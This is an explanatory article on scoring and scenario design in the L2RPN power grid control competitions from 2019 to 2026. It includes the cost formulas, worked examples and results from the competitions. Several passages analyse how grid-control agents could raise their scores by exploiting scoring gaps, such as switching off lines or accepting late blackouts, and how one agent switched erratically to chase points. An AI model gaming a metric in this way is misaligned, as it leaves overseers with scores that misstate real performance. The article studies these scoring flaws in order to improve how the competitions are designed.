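# Scoring and scenario design in power grid control competitions

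## Running a simulated power grid as a competition

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which computer programs operate a simulated electricity transmission grid. The French grid operator RTE launched it in 2019. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), the hope was that reinforcement learning would find cheap ways, overlooked by human operators, to relieve a strained grid. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Each participant submits an agent, a program that chooses an action for every five minutes of simulated time. The organizers run all the agents on the same scenarios, which the participants have not seen, and rank the agents by score. A scenario is one fixed run of demand, generation and maintenance over a few days or a week.

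### How one overloaded line becomes a blackout

A transmission grid carries high-voltage power from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the places where people use it, through lines that meet at substations. Power spreads over all the available paths, with more flowing where electrical resistance is lower, so nobody can send a particular plant's output to a particular town. The flows across the grid change whenever a line is disconnected or a plant changes its output.

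Operators monitor the current in each line, the voltage, and the balance between generation and consumption, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) explains to newcomers. In the 2020 contests, the simulator handled voltage and balance, so the agents had to manage only the currents.

Current heats a power line, and the heat grows with the square of the current. Some of the energy that power stations supply is lost this way, which costs money even when the grid is running normally. Heat also makes the line expand and sag, and if it sags far enough, the current can jump to the ground. Kelly and colleagues give this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Each line therefore has a thermal limit, the largest current it may carry. A line above this limit is overloaded, and it is better to disconnect it than to let it sag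 or burn out.

Disconnection saves the line, but the power it carried has to go somewhere. Take two identical lines side by side, each at 70% of its limit. If one drops out, the other must carry both shares, which puts it at 140%. Unless somebody relieves it, it disconnects too, and its load moves on to lines further away that may have had little room to begin with. This is a cascade, and it can end in a blackout. (Real operators try to stay a step ahead of it by running the grid so that it can withstand the loss of any single element, a rule known as N-1 security.)

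The simulator has a simplified version of this protection, in two stages. If the current rises above 200% of the thermal limit, the line disconnects immediately. A smaller overload disconnects it only after a few steps. The CodaLab page for one of the 2020 contests, *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), gives the number of steps as two in its text and three in its list of parameters. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, give three for the 2026 contest, with a counter that returns to zero once the current is back within the limit. An agent therefore has ten or fifteen simulated minutes to deal with the 140% line in the example.

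If it fails, the scenario may end in a game over. The 2020 rules define this as some demand going unmet, the grid splitting into separate islands, or more than one power plant losing its connection. From 2020 on, a game over is scored as a blackout for the remaining time, so one on Tuesday is penalized far more heavily than one on Sunday evening.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues report that a scenario in the 2026 simulator also ends if the power-flow equations have no solution, or if the agent orders the generators to do something they physically can't. The second condition is partly an artifact of the software, because somebody in a real control room would presumably refuse an impossible order and the power would stay on.

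### Five minutes at the controls

Since 2020 the contests have run on Grid2Op, an open-source Python package from RTE; the 2019 edition used an earlier platform, pypownet. Each time step is five minutes, so a day has 288 steps and a week has 2,016. According to the organizers' slides in TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023), human operators also work from a new snapshot every five minutes.

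*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski et al., 2022) reduces the exchange between agent and simulator to two lines of code. In the first, the agent receives an observation and returns an action. In the second, the simulator applies the action and returns the next observation. The two lines repeat until the scenario ends or the grid collapses.

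The observation covers the flow on every line, production and consumption at every point, the current wiring of the substations, and which lines are out of service and for how long. It also includes a forecast, which looks one step ahead in the 2020 NeurIPS contest and an hour ahead in the 2026 contest.

Grid2Op's "simulate" function lets an agent test an action before taking it by computing the flows the action would produce, given the forecast. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* that all of the top ten teams in both tracks of the NeurIPS contest used it. Agents have limited time to simulate. The organizers eventually gave each agent 30 minutes of computing time for 24 week-long scenarios, or about 37 milliseconds per step for an agent that survives them all. The forecast also leaves out unexpected events. In several editions the simulator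 includes an opponent, a component that disconnects lines without warning, as an attack or a fault would, and agents cannot use "simulate" to find out which line it will disconnect next.

After the agent chooses an action, Grid2Op checks whether it is legal. An illegal action counts as doing nothing. The simulator then moves to the next values of demand and generation, recomputes the power flow over the whole grid, and disconnects lines that have been overloaded for too long.

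The cheapest action available to an agent is a topology action, which reroutes power by switching. The agent can open or close a line, or it can change the connections inside a substation, where lines, generators and consumers attach to one of two conductors called busbars. When everything is on one busbar, the substation is a single junction. Moving some of the connections to the second busbar splits it into two junctions, and the power has to take other routes. This costs next to nothing because the grid operator already owns the equipment, and the larger of the grids in the series offers more than 70,000 ways to do it.

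The other actions change how much power enters the grid and where. Redispatching means ordering some generators to produce more and others less than the market plan specifies, and the operator has to pay their owners for the change. The competitions added it in 2020, after a 2019 edition in which agents could only change the grid's topology. The 2022 edition added curtailment, which means ordering wind or solar plants to produce less than they could, and seven batteries that an agent could charge and discharge.

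The 2020 rules limit an agent to changing one substation and one line per step. The 2023 Paris Region edition split the grid into three zones in which an agent could act independently, and the 2026 rules also apply the limit to each region separately. After changing a line or substation, an agent cannot change it again for a cooldown of three steps, or fifteen minutes.

In *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019) compare these limits to a budget that an agent spends by acting and earns back by waiting. Because of the cooldown, a switch used to relieve a small overload may be unavailable ten minutes later, when a large one arrives. Each five-minute step would otherwise be almost a separate problem.

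### Why the scenarios are secret

Participants submit code, and the organizers run it on their own server so that the scenarios used for scoring stay hidden. A scenario is a fixed set of data, so anyone who had it would know every peak in demand beforehand and could search for a good sequence of actions, then submit a program that simply replays it. That program would score very well but would not work for any other week. Participants train on separate data, which in 2022 consisted of 32 years of simulated operation, plus the means to generate more.

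Since 2020 the contests have generally run in three phases. In the first, a warm-up, teams get used to the submission process, report bugs and ask for missing software, and the organizers can still make changes. The organizers then freeze the environment and begin the validation phase, called the development phase in some editions. Teams do most of their work in this phase, submitting an agent, seeing its score on a hidden validation set, improving it and submitting again. The 2020 NeurIPS rules allowed 20 submissions a day, and teams also learned how long their agent had survived in each scenario.

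With this much feedback, a team that always keeps whichever version scores higher will gradually fit its agent to the validation set, even without seeing any of its scenarios. In the third phase, the test, the organizers therefore run each team's last submission once on a separate hidden test set, and only this result decides the final ranking. Marot and colleagues say the purpose is to avoid overfitting, the tendency of a program to do well on the cases that shaped it and worse on new ones. CodaLab's *L2RPN Delft 2023* (2023) has the same sequence, followed by a "legacy" phase in which latecomers could compare themselves with the winners.

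A hidden test set protects against memorization, but whether its weeks resemble those that worry real grid operators depends on how the organizers chose them.

### The score and the reward

The organizers of these contests rank agents by a score computed over whole scenarios. This score is easy to confuse with the reward, which a learning agent receives after each step of its training and which the participant chooses. The NeurIPS rules let teams use any reward and encouraged them to choose it carefully. An agent does not have to learn at all, and some successful entries have relied on hand-written rules and search.

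One reason to train an agent on something other than the score is that a simpler signal can be easier to learn from. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tested this on the small grid of the 2019 edition, with agents that look ahead through a tree of possible actions, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. The study trained the same kind of agent on six different rewards and counted how many steps it survived out of 8,064 (four weeks). A reward for survival alone did best, with an average peak of 7,937 steps. A reward based on energy losses reached 6,705, though those runs were slow and ran out of time before training finished. A composite reward with several aims reached 4,484.

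The experiment also used survival to compare the agents, which may be why a survival reward did best, and it leaves open which reward leads to the cheapest operation. But it shows that a strong agent can be trained without using prices at all. The score matters when a team uses the leaderboard to decide which version to keep.

### The editions

The series ran every year from 2019 to 2023, and most editions were attached to a conference and named after it. The European research project AI4REALNET followed with a power grid contest in 2026. It had announced the contest in its *AI Competitions*, along with contests for railways and air traffic.

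| Year | Edition | Substations | What the score combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | IJCNN | 14 | Spare capacity on the lines; zero for any scenario with a game over |
| 2020 | WCCI | 36 | Costs of energy losses, redispatching and blackouts |
| 2020 | NeurIPS | 36 (robustness track), 118 (adaptability track) | Costs of energy losses, redispatching and blackouts |
| 2021 | ICAPS | 36 | Operation score (70%) and alarm score (30%) |
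| 2022 | WCCI | 118 | Costs of energy losses, the agent's actions (now including batteries) and blackouts |
| 2023 | Delft | 118 | As in 2022, of which it was a remake |
| 2023 | Paris Region | 118 | Operation score, use of renewable energy, and warnings of possible failure |
| 2026 | AI4REALNET | 118 | Operation score (80%) and low-carbon score (20%) |

The operation score in the later rows is the 2020 cost score expressed on a scale from -100 to 100. The grids also grew over the years. The first had 20 lines and 5 generators. The 118-substation grid, adapted from a standard test network, has 186 lines and, since 2022, 62 generators.

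In 2021 the organizers set aside 30% of the score for alarms, which agents had to raise when they were about to fail. Agents had become better at finishing scenarios, but Marot (2022), one of the organizers at RTE, judged them still far from able to run a grid alone and expected that operators would not trust them to. An assistant that warns human operators seemed a more realistic aim. The 2023 Paris Region edition used a different form of warning. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), the winning company's own account, describes agents that had to raise an alert when they expected to be unable to cope with a line failure in the coming hour. Among the top three, Artelys scored highest for its warnings and lowest for its use of renewable energy, so the order could have been different with other weights.

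The scoring in each row of the table covers only some parts of an operator's job. Teams have every reason to limit whatever lowers their score, but no reason to limit anything else. An agent can therefore climb the leaderboard by running the grid better or by exploiting something the organizers forgot to penalize, so a higher score may not mean better grid operation.

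## The 2019 competition: points for spare line capacity, zero for any blackout

The first competition ran for six weeks from May 2019. Agents could use only topology actions, and the score contained no prices. At every step an agent earned points for unused capacity on the lines, but it lost all of them if the scenario ended in a game over.

### How a line earned points

A line's margin is the share of its thermal limit that is still free:

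margin = max(0, 1 − current / thermal limit)

A line at 70% of its limit has a margin of 0.3, and an overloaded line has a margin of zero. The organizers did not simply add up the margins. As Marot and colleagues explain in their paper on the 2019 edition, they first put each margin through a curve:

points = 1 − (1 − margin)²

Up to the thermal limit, this equals 1 minus the square of the line's loading. The winning team's paper, *AI-Based Autonomous Line Flow Control via Topology Adjustment for Maximizing Time-Series ATCs* (Lan, Duan and colleagues, 2019), uses this form. An empty line earns one point, a line at half its limit earns 0.75, and a line at or above its limit earns nothing. The score for a step is the sum over all 20 lines, or zero if the agent tried an illegal action.

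Take three lines loaded at 95%, 50% and 20%, and suppose an agent finds a switch that moves ten percentage points of loading from the first line to the third. (In a real grid the shift would rarely be so neat.)

| Line | Loading before | Points before | Loading after | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 0.10 | 85% | 0.28 |
| Second | 50% | 0.75 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Third | 20% | 0.96 | 30% | 0.91 |
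| Sum | | 1.81 | | 1.94 |

The plain margins add up to 1.35 both before and after, so without the curve the agent would have gained nothing. The organizers wanted to reward the change because the line at 95% will soon stop the grid from carrying more power, while extra room on a nearly idle line is of little use. They intended the sum as a proxy for the spare capacity of the whole grid.

They also expected high scores to go with lower energy losses and slower aging of the lines. The link to losses is reasonable but rough. The points lost on a line grow with the square of the current, as its heat does. But the score compares the current with the line's limit, whereas the energy lost depends on the line's resistance.

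The shape of the curve matters, as an error in the documentation shows. RTE later kept the 2019 score in Grid2Op as a built-in training reward. *Source code for grid2op.Reward.l2RPNReward* describes this reward as the sum of the squared margins, but the code itself computes the 2019 formula. With squared margins, the shift in the example would lower the sum from 0.89 to 0.76, and an agent would do best by putting even more power on the fullest lines.

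The actual formula also has weaknesses. One is that every line at or above its thermal limit earns zero, so an agent gets no points for bringing a line down from 140% to 105% of its limit. If the power it moved raises another line from 40% to 75%, that line's points drop from 0.84 to 0.44. The step score then falls even though the agent has reduced an overload.

Marot and colleagues concluded that their score was a poor reward to learn from because it has no gradient once a line is overloaded, leaving a learning program no small differences in reward to follow. The second-place team, Learning_RL, trained its agent on its own reward, which heavily penalized overloads. The winners kept the organizers' formula, averaged over the lines, but set the reward to −1 for a game over. Later teams made similar changes. Van der Sar and colleagues list an agent from 2020 whose reward subtracted 200 points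 for a game over and 50 times the excess on each overloaded line, or 20 points for a line at 140%.

A less obvious weakness is that RTE's code gives the full point to any line with no current, including one that has been switched off. Suppose two lines with the same resistance run side by side and carry 400 amperes each, and the smaller has a limit of 1,000 amperes and the larger a limit of 4,000. Together they earn 1.83 points. If the agent opens the smaller line, the larger one carries all 800 amperes at 20% of its limit, and the pair earns 1.96. Either line could have carried all the current alone before the switch, but now losing the larger line would cut the connection. An operator bound by N-1 security would have good reason to refuse this move, even though it raises the score. Most teams avoided line switching because it often made things worse when the grid was already strained.

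A scenario's score was the sum of its step scores, or zero if there was a game over, even in the last hour. The total score was the sum over all scenarios, so a three-day scenario was worth about three times as much as a one-day scenario.

### Setting the limits

The organizers designed the simulated grid to be realistic, feasible (some sequence of permitted actions should get an agent to the end), and interesting (some scenarios should be hard to finish and most should be hard to optimize). Feasibility and interest conflict because harder scenarios are more likely to have no solution.

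The organizers did most of the balancing by setting the thermal limits. The 14-substation grid is a standard test network that comes without any, so they had to invent them. Marot (2020) explains the reasoning in the slides *Learning to Run a Power Network in a sustainable world*. A grid company sizes a new line for roughly the largest flow it expects over a year. Years later, the system has changed and the flow sometimes exceeds what the line can carry. Some lines are therefore congested for a few percent of the time.

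The layout of the grid further narrowed the choice of line limits. Two corridors, one western and one eastern, connect the transmission grid in the south to a distribution grid in the north. If both were overloaded at once, there would be no third path for the power. The organizers therefore set tight limits mainly along the western corridor and gave the other lines more capacity than they ever needed in the standard wiring. With these limits and an agent that does nothing, overloads occur about 3% of the time, or roughly 20 hours in a four-week scenario.

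Overloads were concentrated at certain times. The demand data are modeled on French winter months, and the organizers added wind and solar plants to the test network. In 50 representative monthly scenarios, about half of the overloads fell in the evening peak, from 6 p.m. onwards, and nearly a third around midday, when solar output was high. More than a third fell on Wednesdays and fewer than one in two hundred on weekends.

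To see whether the overloads could be solved, the organizers ran very simple agents, each of which set the grid to one topology and kept it there. Together, these agents solved 85% of the overloads. A greedy agent, which simulates every single action and takes the one that looks best at that moment, did not do well on all scenarios because it tended to get stuck in bad configurations. The organizers took these results as evidence that the game was winnable but not trivial.

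A drawback of tuning the limits this way is that an agent may need little beyond a handful of known topologies, if those relieve most of the overloads. Learning_RL's agent ended up acting on only two of the 14 substations and still came second.

The 2019 grid also had no line failures and no maintenance. On such a small network, losing a line would often have left the agent with no way out, so the organizers left such events out, and all the overloads came from peaks in demand or generation. It was a sensible choice for a first attempt, but it meant that the contest did not touch N-1 security. An agent had no reason to prepare for the loss of a line, because no line ever failed unless it was overloaded first. (When that happened, the rules were somewhat stricter than in later editions. Lan and colleagues report that a line above 150% of its limit tripped at once, and that a tripped line stayed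 out for at least 50 minutes.)

### Ten test scenarios

For the final ranking, the organizers picked ten secret scenarios, each one to three days long. The validation scenarios contained different data but met the same selection criteria.

The organizers used the simple agents to sort the scenarios by difficulty. According to Marot's slides, the test set had two easy scenarios, which the do-nothing agent finishes, and six of medium difficulty, where doing nothing fails but one of the simple agents succeeds. None of the simple agents could solve the two hard ones. The range of difficulty was partly meant to prevent ties, since many teams would have finished all ten scenarios if every one had been easy.

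The scenarios also differed in their overloads. Some had them in the morning and others at the evening peak, so an agent that had learned to handle only one time of day would do poorly in some scenarios. One scenario had no overloads and was meant to catch agents that act at random, since any harm there would come from the agent's own actions. In a few others, the overloads went away by themselves, and an agent that rushed to fix them could make things worse. These last two kinds seem well chosen, because grid operators also need to know when to leave the grid alone.

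The organizers also varied the day of the week, to make sure that agents could cope with more than one daily pattern. They varied the scenario length because different lengths favor different agents. A greedy agent can do well for a day, but over three days the effects of its hasty choices accumulate, and a more stable agent has the advantage.

Each agent was also limited to 20 minutes of computing time, ten times what the do-nothing agent needed, and got no score if it ran over. The limit was hardest on expert systems and tree searches, which simulate many actions before choosing one.

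### Who finished

About 100 people signed up, and 15 of them were active, with many submissions a week. L2RPN's *Competitions*, the official results page, describes the contest as tight for the top five teams. Geirina, a research institute of the Chinese grid operator State Grid, won with an agent that combined a neural network with a few expert rules. The network suggested promising actions, and the agent simulated them before picking one. The agent did nothing if every line was below 88.5% of its limit. Learning_RL's agent never used the simulator's "simulate" function during the test and took whatever action its network had learned.

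Only three agents finished all ten test scenarios, and two of them came from Geirina. Two other agents, Kamikaze and Smart Dispatcher, finished every validation scenario but failed one test scenario. A sixth agent, based on a greedy tree search, failed one validation scenario and one test scenario.

A clean record on ten scenarios is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails on one scenario in twenty still has a 60% chance of getting through ten in a row, and an agent that fails on one in ten has a 35% chance. The ten scenarios together covered at most 30 days, about as long as one of the monthly scenarios that teams had received for training.

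The organizers afterwards ran three of the agents on a larger batch of those monthly scenarios. The winning agent failed 5, Smart Dispatcher 9 and Learning_RL 11. All three failed scenario 37. Learning_RL had completed the test without a failure and Smart Dispatcher had not, yet Smart Dispatcher failed slightly fewer of the monthly scenarios. The agents' creators had access to these scenarios during training, which if anything makes the failures look worse. Marot and colleagues concluded that their selection criteria needed adjusting.

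### An oracle that knows the future

Another problem was that nobody knew the highest achievable score. To find it, the organizers computed an oracle, a reference solution that uses full knowledge of the scenario, including future events.

The organizers began with a short list of useful actions: 13 ways of wiring five of the substations, and four lines that could be opened. Combining these gave thousands of topologies. The organizers ran the whole scenario with each topology held fixed and recorded its score at each step. They then linked each topology to the ones an agent could reach from it in the next step under the rules. Every route through this network is a possible way of operating the grid, and the best route is the one that earns the most points. Finding it is a longest-path problem, which is hard in general but easy here because time only runs forward, so no route can loop back.

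A small example shows what the oracle can do that an agent can't. Suppose there are three topologies, A, B and C, and it's possible to switch between A and B or between B and C, but not directly between A and C. Over three steps, A scores 16, 16 and 14, B scores 15 each time, and C scores 13, 14 and 18. Both start in A. An agent that always takes the highest score available stays in A for the second step and moves to B for the third, for a total of 47 points. The oracle moves to B for the second step, where it scores one point less than it would in A, then switches to C and scores 18, for a total of 49.

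The oracle beat every agent while respecting the operational rules. It is not a strict upper bound, because it considered only a few thousand topologies out of an enormous number, but it is close enough to measure the agents against. The organizers rescaled the scores so that the do-nothing agent got 0 and the oracle 100:

normalized score = 100 × (agent − do-nothing) / (oracle − do-nothing)

For this purpose they computed the do-nothing score with line disconnections and game overs turned off, so it reflected only how well the flows were spread. The winning agent's normalized scores on the ten scenarios ranged from 47 to 93 and averaged about 72. Smart Dispatcher averaged about 43. It scored −10.5 in one scenario, slightly worse than doing nothing, and did better than the winner in two others.

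The oracle acted every two to three steps on average, or every 10 to 15 minutes. Most agents acted far less often. Smart Dispatcher was the exception because it kept trying to improve its score. When the grid was heavily loaded, it switched back and forth erratically, and Marot and colleagues suspected that it was causing some of the overloads.

### Survival first

The organizers concluded from the gap to the oracle and the small number of actions that the teams had concentrated on survival and neglected the other half of the task, which was to keep optimizing the flows. They blamed this at least partly on their own scoring, because a single game over was enough to keep a team from winning. The short length of the competition also led teams to focus on avoiding failure.

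The winning team's tests give an idea of how lopsided the incentives were. Lan and colleagues ran several versions of their agent on 200 unseen one-day scenarios. The versions differed mainly in how heavily loaded a line had to be before the agent acted.

| Agent | Game overs in 200 days | Mean score, all days | Mean score, days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 91 | 2,471 | 4,535 |
| Trained agent, no threshold | 7 | 4,270 | 4,424 |
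| Acts above 85% | 0 | 4,253 | 4,253 |
| Acts above 92.5% | 0 | 4,493 | 4,493 |
| Acts above 97.5% | 2 | 4,446 | 4,491 |

Raising the threshold from 85% to 92.5% gained the agent about 240 points a day. A game over lost the agent the whole day's score, roughly 4,500 points, so one failure cancelled the gain from almost 19 days. A team with limited time would do better to prevent occasional failures before trying to gain the extra 240 points.

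The do-nothing agent has the highest mean score on the days it survived, but this is weak evidence for never acting, because those 109 days were the ones on which little went wrong, and the lines were presumably less loaded to begin with. A fairer comparison is between the versions that survived all 200 days, and there too the agent that waited longer before acting scored higher. The interventions kept the grid running, but they seem to have reduced spare line capacity. Marot and colleagues noticed something similar in the test, where the winning agent's topology kept drifting away from the standard wiring.

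The organizers' explanation is plausible, though the evidence for it is indirect. The oracle knew the future and the agents did not, so no agent could have closed the whole gap under any scoring design. An operator probably would not want the oracle's behavior either. It acted every two to three steps, which is about 290 to 430 switching operations over a three-day scenario on a grid of 14 substations, mostly to gain a little more room on lines that were not in danger. The score did not penalize switching. Van der Sar and colleagues, summarizing the practice of later teams, advise against interfering often while the grid is safe, because it makes the grid less stable. By that standard, some of the inaction that the organizers counted as neglect was good operation.

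Giving zero for the whole scenario after any blackout left teams with little reason to care about anything else. It was still reasonable to put survival first, since a blackout does far more harm than a poorly balanced grid. Marot and colleagues ended their paper by calling for more representative scores. In 2020 the organizers scored agents on the cost of operation instead of spare line capacity, but the best agents again did little to reduce energy losses.

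## The 2020 cost score and its scale from -100 to 100

In 2020 the organizers began scoring agents on cost instead of spare line capacity. For each scenario, they calculated the cost of running the grid for a week, including a heavy charge for any time spent in blackout, and converted it to a score from -100 to 100.

### What an agent pays for

The contest page on CodaLab sets out the costs for each five-minute step. One of them is the cost of energy losses:

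energy losses = sum over all lines of (resistance × current²)

cost of losses = energy losses × marginal price

A grid company has to buy the energy that its lines lose as heat, so these losses are a real cost. The cost function in Grid2Op computes them as generation minus consumption. It takes the marginal price, which is the price of one more megawatt-hour, from the most expensive generator running at that moment.

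Thermal limits, which determined every point in 2019, do not appear in this formula. Safety affects the 2020 score only through actual blackouts. An agent gets no credit for spare capacity when it keeps every line below 60% of its limit, and running a line at 99% adds only the cost of the energy lost as heat.

Redispatching has its own formula:

cost of redispatching = 2 × redispatched energy × marginal price

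The factor of 2 is there because the operator pays for both sides of a redispatch. If one plant produces 100 MW more than planned, others have to produce 100 MW less. Grid2Op gets the same figure by adding up how far each generator is from its planned output, in either direction. It does this at every step, so if an agent moves a generator on Monday and never moves it back, the change adds to the cost all week.

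Topology actions cost nothing in the formulas, although CodaLab's wording is "mostly free". In slides from July 2020, Marot put "0$" next to topology, "$$$" next to redispatching and "$$$$$" next to load shedding. Load shedding, which was not available to the agents, means deliberately cutting off some customers. The prices fit the contest's aim of finding cheap alternatives to redispatching. The contest page also mentions an avoidable rise of €1 billion a year in redispatching costs in Germany. But free switching kept a weakness from 2019, because an agent could rewire substations as often as the rules allowed with no charge for wear on the equipment.

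Then there is the blackout:

cost of blackout = demand × marginal price × β, with β greater than 1

The score adds this cost for every step between the game over and the scheduled end of the scenario. The contest page gives no value for β (beta), the factor by which an undelivered megawatt-hour costs more than a delivered one. The scoring code uses the whole grid's demand, even if the game over began with a single town losing its supply. The organizers acknowledged that real blackouts eventually end and that they cause additional damage to the economy, but left both out for simplicity.

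The cost of a scenario is the sum of all this:

cost of scenario = (losses + redispatching) for every step survived + blackout cost for every step after that

### One week, worked through

In a hypothetical week of 2,016 steps, demand stays at 1,000 MW, losses at 20 MW and the price at €40 per megawatt-hour. A blackout costs 12 times the price of the energy, a factor taken from the public scoring code. The do-nothing baseline fails at step 504, a quarter of the way through.

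A week of losses costs 20 MW × 168 hours × €40, or €134,400. One five-minute step of blackout costs 1,000 MW × 1/12 hour × €40 × 12, or €40,000, so seventeen minutes without power cost about as much as a week of losses. A blackout lasting the whole week would cost €80.6 million. The do-nothing agent, which is in blackout for three quarters of the week, has a total cost of €60.5 million.

CodaLab notes that it is hard to compare agents on numbers of this size, which in the real scenarios could reach billions. The organizers therefore assigned fixed scores to four reference costs, or anchors, and interpolated between them:

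- A blackout from the first step scores -100.
- The do-nothing agent scores 0.
- Finishing the scenario scores 80, if the only actions are to put lines back into service after maintenance. To get this cost, the organizers ran such an agent with the automatic disconnection of overloaded lines turned off, so that it could not fail.
- The same run with energy losses 20% lower scores 100.

| Run | Losses | Redispatching | Blackout | Total cost | Score |
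|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout from the first step | €0 | €0 | €80,640,000 | €80,640,000 | -100 |
| Do-nothing, fails at step 504 | €33,600 | €0 | €60,480,000 | €60,513,600 | 0 |
| Fails at step 1,008 | €67,200 | €0 | €40,320,000 | €40,387,200 | 26.7 |
| Finishes, 100 MW redispatched all week | €134,400 | €1,344,000 | €0 | €1,478,400 | 78.2 |
| Finishes, lines only reconnected | €134,400 | €0 | €0 | €134,400 | 80 |
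| Finishes, losses 5% lower | €127,680 | €0 | €0 | €127,680 | 85 |
| Finishes, losses 20% lower | €107,520 | €0 | €0 | €107,520 | 100 |

The agent that fails at step 1,008 saves €20.1 million compared with doing nothing. Finishing would save €60.4 million and earn 80 points, so the agent gets a third of those points, or about 27.

Nobody had shown that a score of 100 was possible. The 2019 oracle was a real sequence of actions, but the 20% saving was an assumption and, according to the contest page, is probably out of reach in most scenarios. van der Sar and colleagues describe 100 as the score of an oracle agent that optimizes all energy losses, which makes it sound as though 100 was known to be achievable.

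With constant demand, there is a simple formula for an agent that never redispatches. If do-nothing fails at step d and the agent fails later, at step t, then

score = 80 × (t − d) / (2,016 − d)

The price and β both cancel out. For an agent that fails, the score is essentially its survival time on a different scale.

Results from the 2022 contest's environment, which kept the same anchors, fit this fairly well. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports a median survival of 229 steps for do-nothing, 1,014 for a greedy agent and 1,263 for the longest-lived agent. For week-long scenarios, the formula gives the greedy agent 35 points and the longest-lived agent 46, while their median scores were 37 and 42. An exact match would be surprising, because medians don't show differences between scenarios and real demand varies.

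Other authors have interpreted the scale differently. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) uses the same kind of cost but awards 100 points for a cost 80% below that of do-nothing (the caption under its results gives 20%). In the example, an agent could score 100 by the 80% standard and still leave the grid in blackout for the last 25 hours of the week. It would score 64 on the organizers' scale, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

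### What one point costs

The contest page calls the conversion a set of "linear transformations" that make the scores easier to read. Each piece is linear, but the slope changes at every anchor. In the example, one point is worth about €201,000 below 0, €755,000 between 0 and 80, and €1,344 above 80. A euro saved above 80 therefore adds about 560 times as many points as a euro saved just below 80.

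If every week were like the one in the example, an agent that cut losses by 20% in 23 weeks would save about €618,000, but a blackout in the last 80 minutes of the 24th week would cost it more than that. If the organizers had simply added up the costs, energy losses would have been negligible compared with blackouts, and no team would have had a reason to work on them. On the converted scale, the same agent gains 460 points for its savings and loses less than one point for the blackout. The organizers evidently wanted teams to work on losses, and they used the scale rather than the prices to encourage it.

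However, the incentive applies only to an agent that scores above 80, and redispatching makes that score hard to reach. The range from 80 to 100 covers a cost difference of €26,880. Redispatching 100 MW costs €8,000 an hour, so an agent that does this for more than about 3 hours and 20 minutes in the week stays below 80 even if it achieves the full 20% cut in losses. Below 80, a 5% cut in losses earns less than a hundredth of a point, instead of the 5 points it earns above 80.

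This feature is odd, because an operator who has had to redispatch one day still wants low losses the next. It may partly explain why no team at NeurIPS won any of the points for losses.

The leaderboard showed the average score across all 24 scenarios, as Marot and colleagues describe in their review of the NeurIPS contest. An agent that exceeded its computing time got -100. Averaging the converted scores gave every week equal weight, whereas a sum of costs would have given more weight to winter weeks, when demand is higher and a blackout leaves more of it unserved.

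### When doing nothing is enough

In some scenarios the do-nothing agent reaches the end. Its cost, which normally scores 0, then equals the cost that normally scores 80. The organizers kept the 0 and dropped the 80, so an agent that finishes such a scenario with the same losses as do-nothing gets 0 points, and all the points up to 100 are for reducing losses.

The rule confused even the team that had won in 2019. In *Score Issue*, a post on the forum of a practice contest with the small 14-substation grid, the team, writing as djmax008 (2020), asked why an agent that had played an entire scenario without a blackout had scored -0.0. Benjamin Donnot, one of the organizers, replied that this was not a bug. The agent had not reduced the losses, and it had done no better than an agent that does nothing, which also reached the end of this scenario.

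The reply is consistent with the published rule, and the rule is sensible because an agent should not get 80 points for completing a scenario in which the grid needs no intervention. The scoring also gave teams a reason to consider losses in quiet weeks, when a real operator would have time to deal with them.

But the rule makes some scenarios far more sensitive to losses than others. In the example, if the do-nothing agent also finished, a 5% cut in losses would be worth 25 points instead of 5. Each point above zero would then correspond to €269 of cost, and each point below zero to about €805,000. An agent that redispatched 100 MW all week for no reason would therefore lose only 1.7 points.

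Scores also jump abruptly between scenarios that do-nothing survives and those it fails. If do-nothing fails five minutes before the end of the week, an agent that finishes with ordinary losses gets 80 points, but the same run would have scored 0 if do-nothing had lasted those five minutes.

### Blackouts in the last hours

In their design for the 2022 contest, Serré and colleagues state that an agent that completes a scenario will always score better than one that fails, even if the failing agent's actions were cheaper. They reason that a blackout costs much more than anything else. The 2022 scoring class in Grid2Op is built on the 2020 one, so the example can be used to test this claim.

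The week of redispatching in the table cost €1,344,000. Each step of blackout costs €40,000, minus the €67 of losses the agent no longer pays for, so the redispatching cost as much as 33.7 steps of blackout. An agent that never redispatches and lets the grid collapse with 33 steps (2 hours and 45 minutes) to go therefore pays slightly less than the agent that kept the power on all week, and scores 78.25 against 78.22. The statement is therefore false as a general rule, though the margin here is tiny.

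The score can be much lower if do-nothing fails late. If it fails at step 2,000, with 80 minutes left, its cost is about €773,000, which by definition scores 0. The agent that redispatches all week and finishes still costs €1,478,400 and scores -0.9, which is worse than doing nothing, although every consumer had power for the whole week.

The break-even point depends mainly on how much energy the agent redispatches and on β:

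break-even steps = 2 × redispatched power × 2,016 / (β × demand − losses)

The price cancels out again. If β were 2, which the published condition would also allow, the agent could leave the grid in blackout for the last 203 steps, about 17 hours, and the blackout would still cost less than the week of redispatching. Serré and colleagues describe the blackout cost as the energy left to supply times the current price, with no extra factor. Under that definition, and at the 2020 price for redispatching, the blackout could last 411 steps, or 34 hours, and still cost less. β would have to be above 400 for a single step of blackout to cost more than this week of redispatching.

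It would be hard for an agent to exploit this by giving up near the end. Redispatching 100 MW costs €667 per step, while a blackout costs €40,000, so if the grid is about to collapse and redispatching can save it, an agent should redispatch however little time is left. An agent that only responds to trouble would rarely run up a week's worth of redispatching costs, so the statement by Serré and colleagues is close to true for such agents.

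Precautions, however, do not always improve the score. Suppose that 100 MW of redispatching all week would keep the grid safe if a certain line fails. A blackout at a random moment costs about €40 million on average, since about half the week is still to come. The precaution therefore lowers the expected cost only if it reduces the chance of a blackout by more than about 3 percentage points. If the reduction is smaller, the agent scores better on average without it. An operator who follows N-1 security would have to take the precaution regardless of how likely the failure is.

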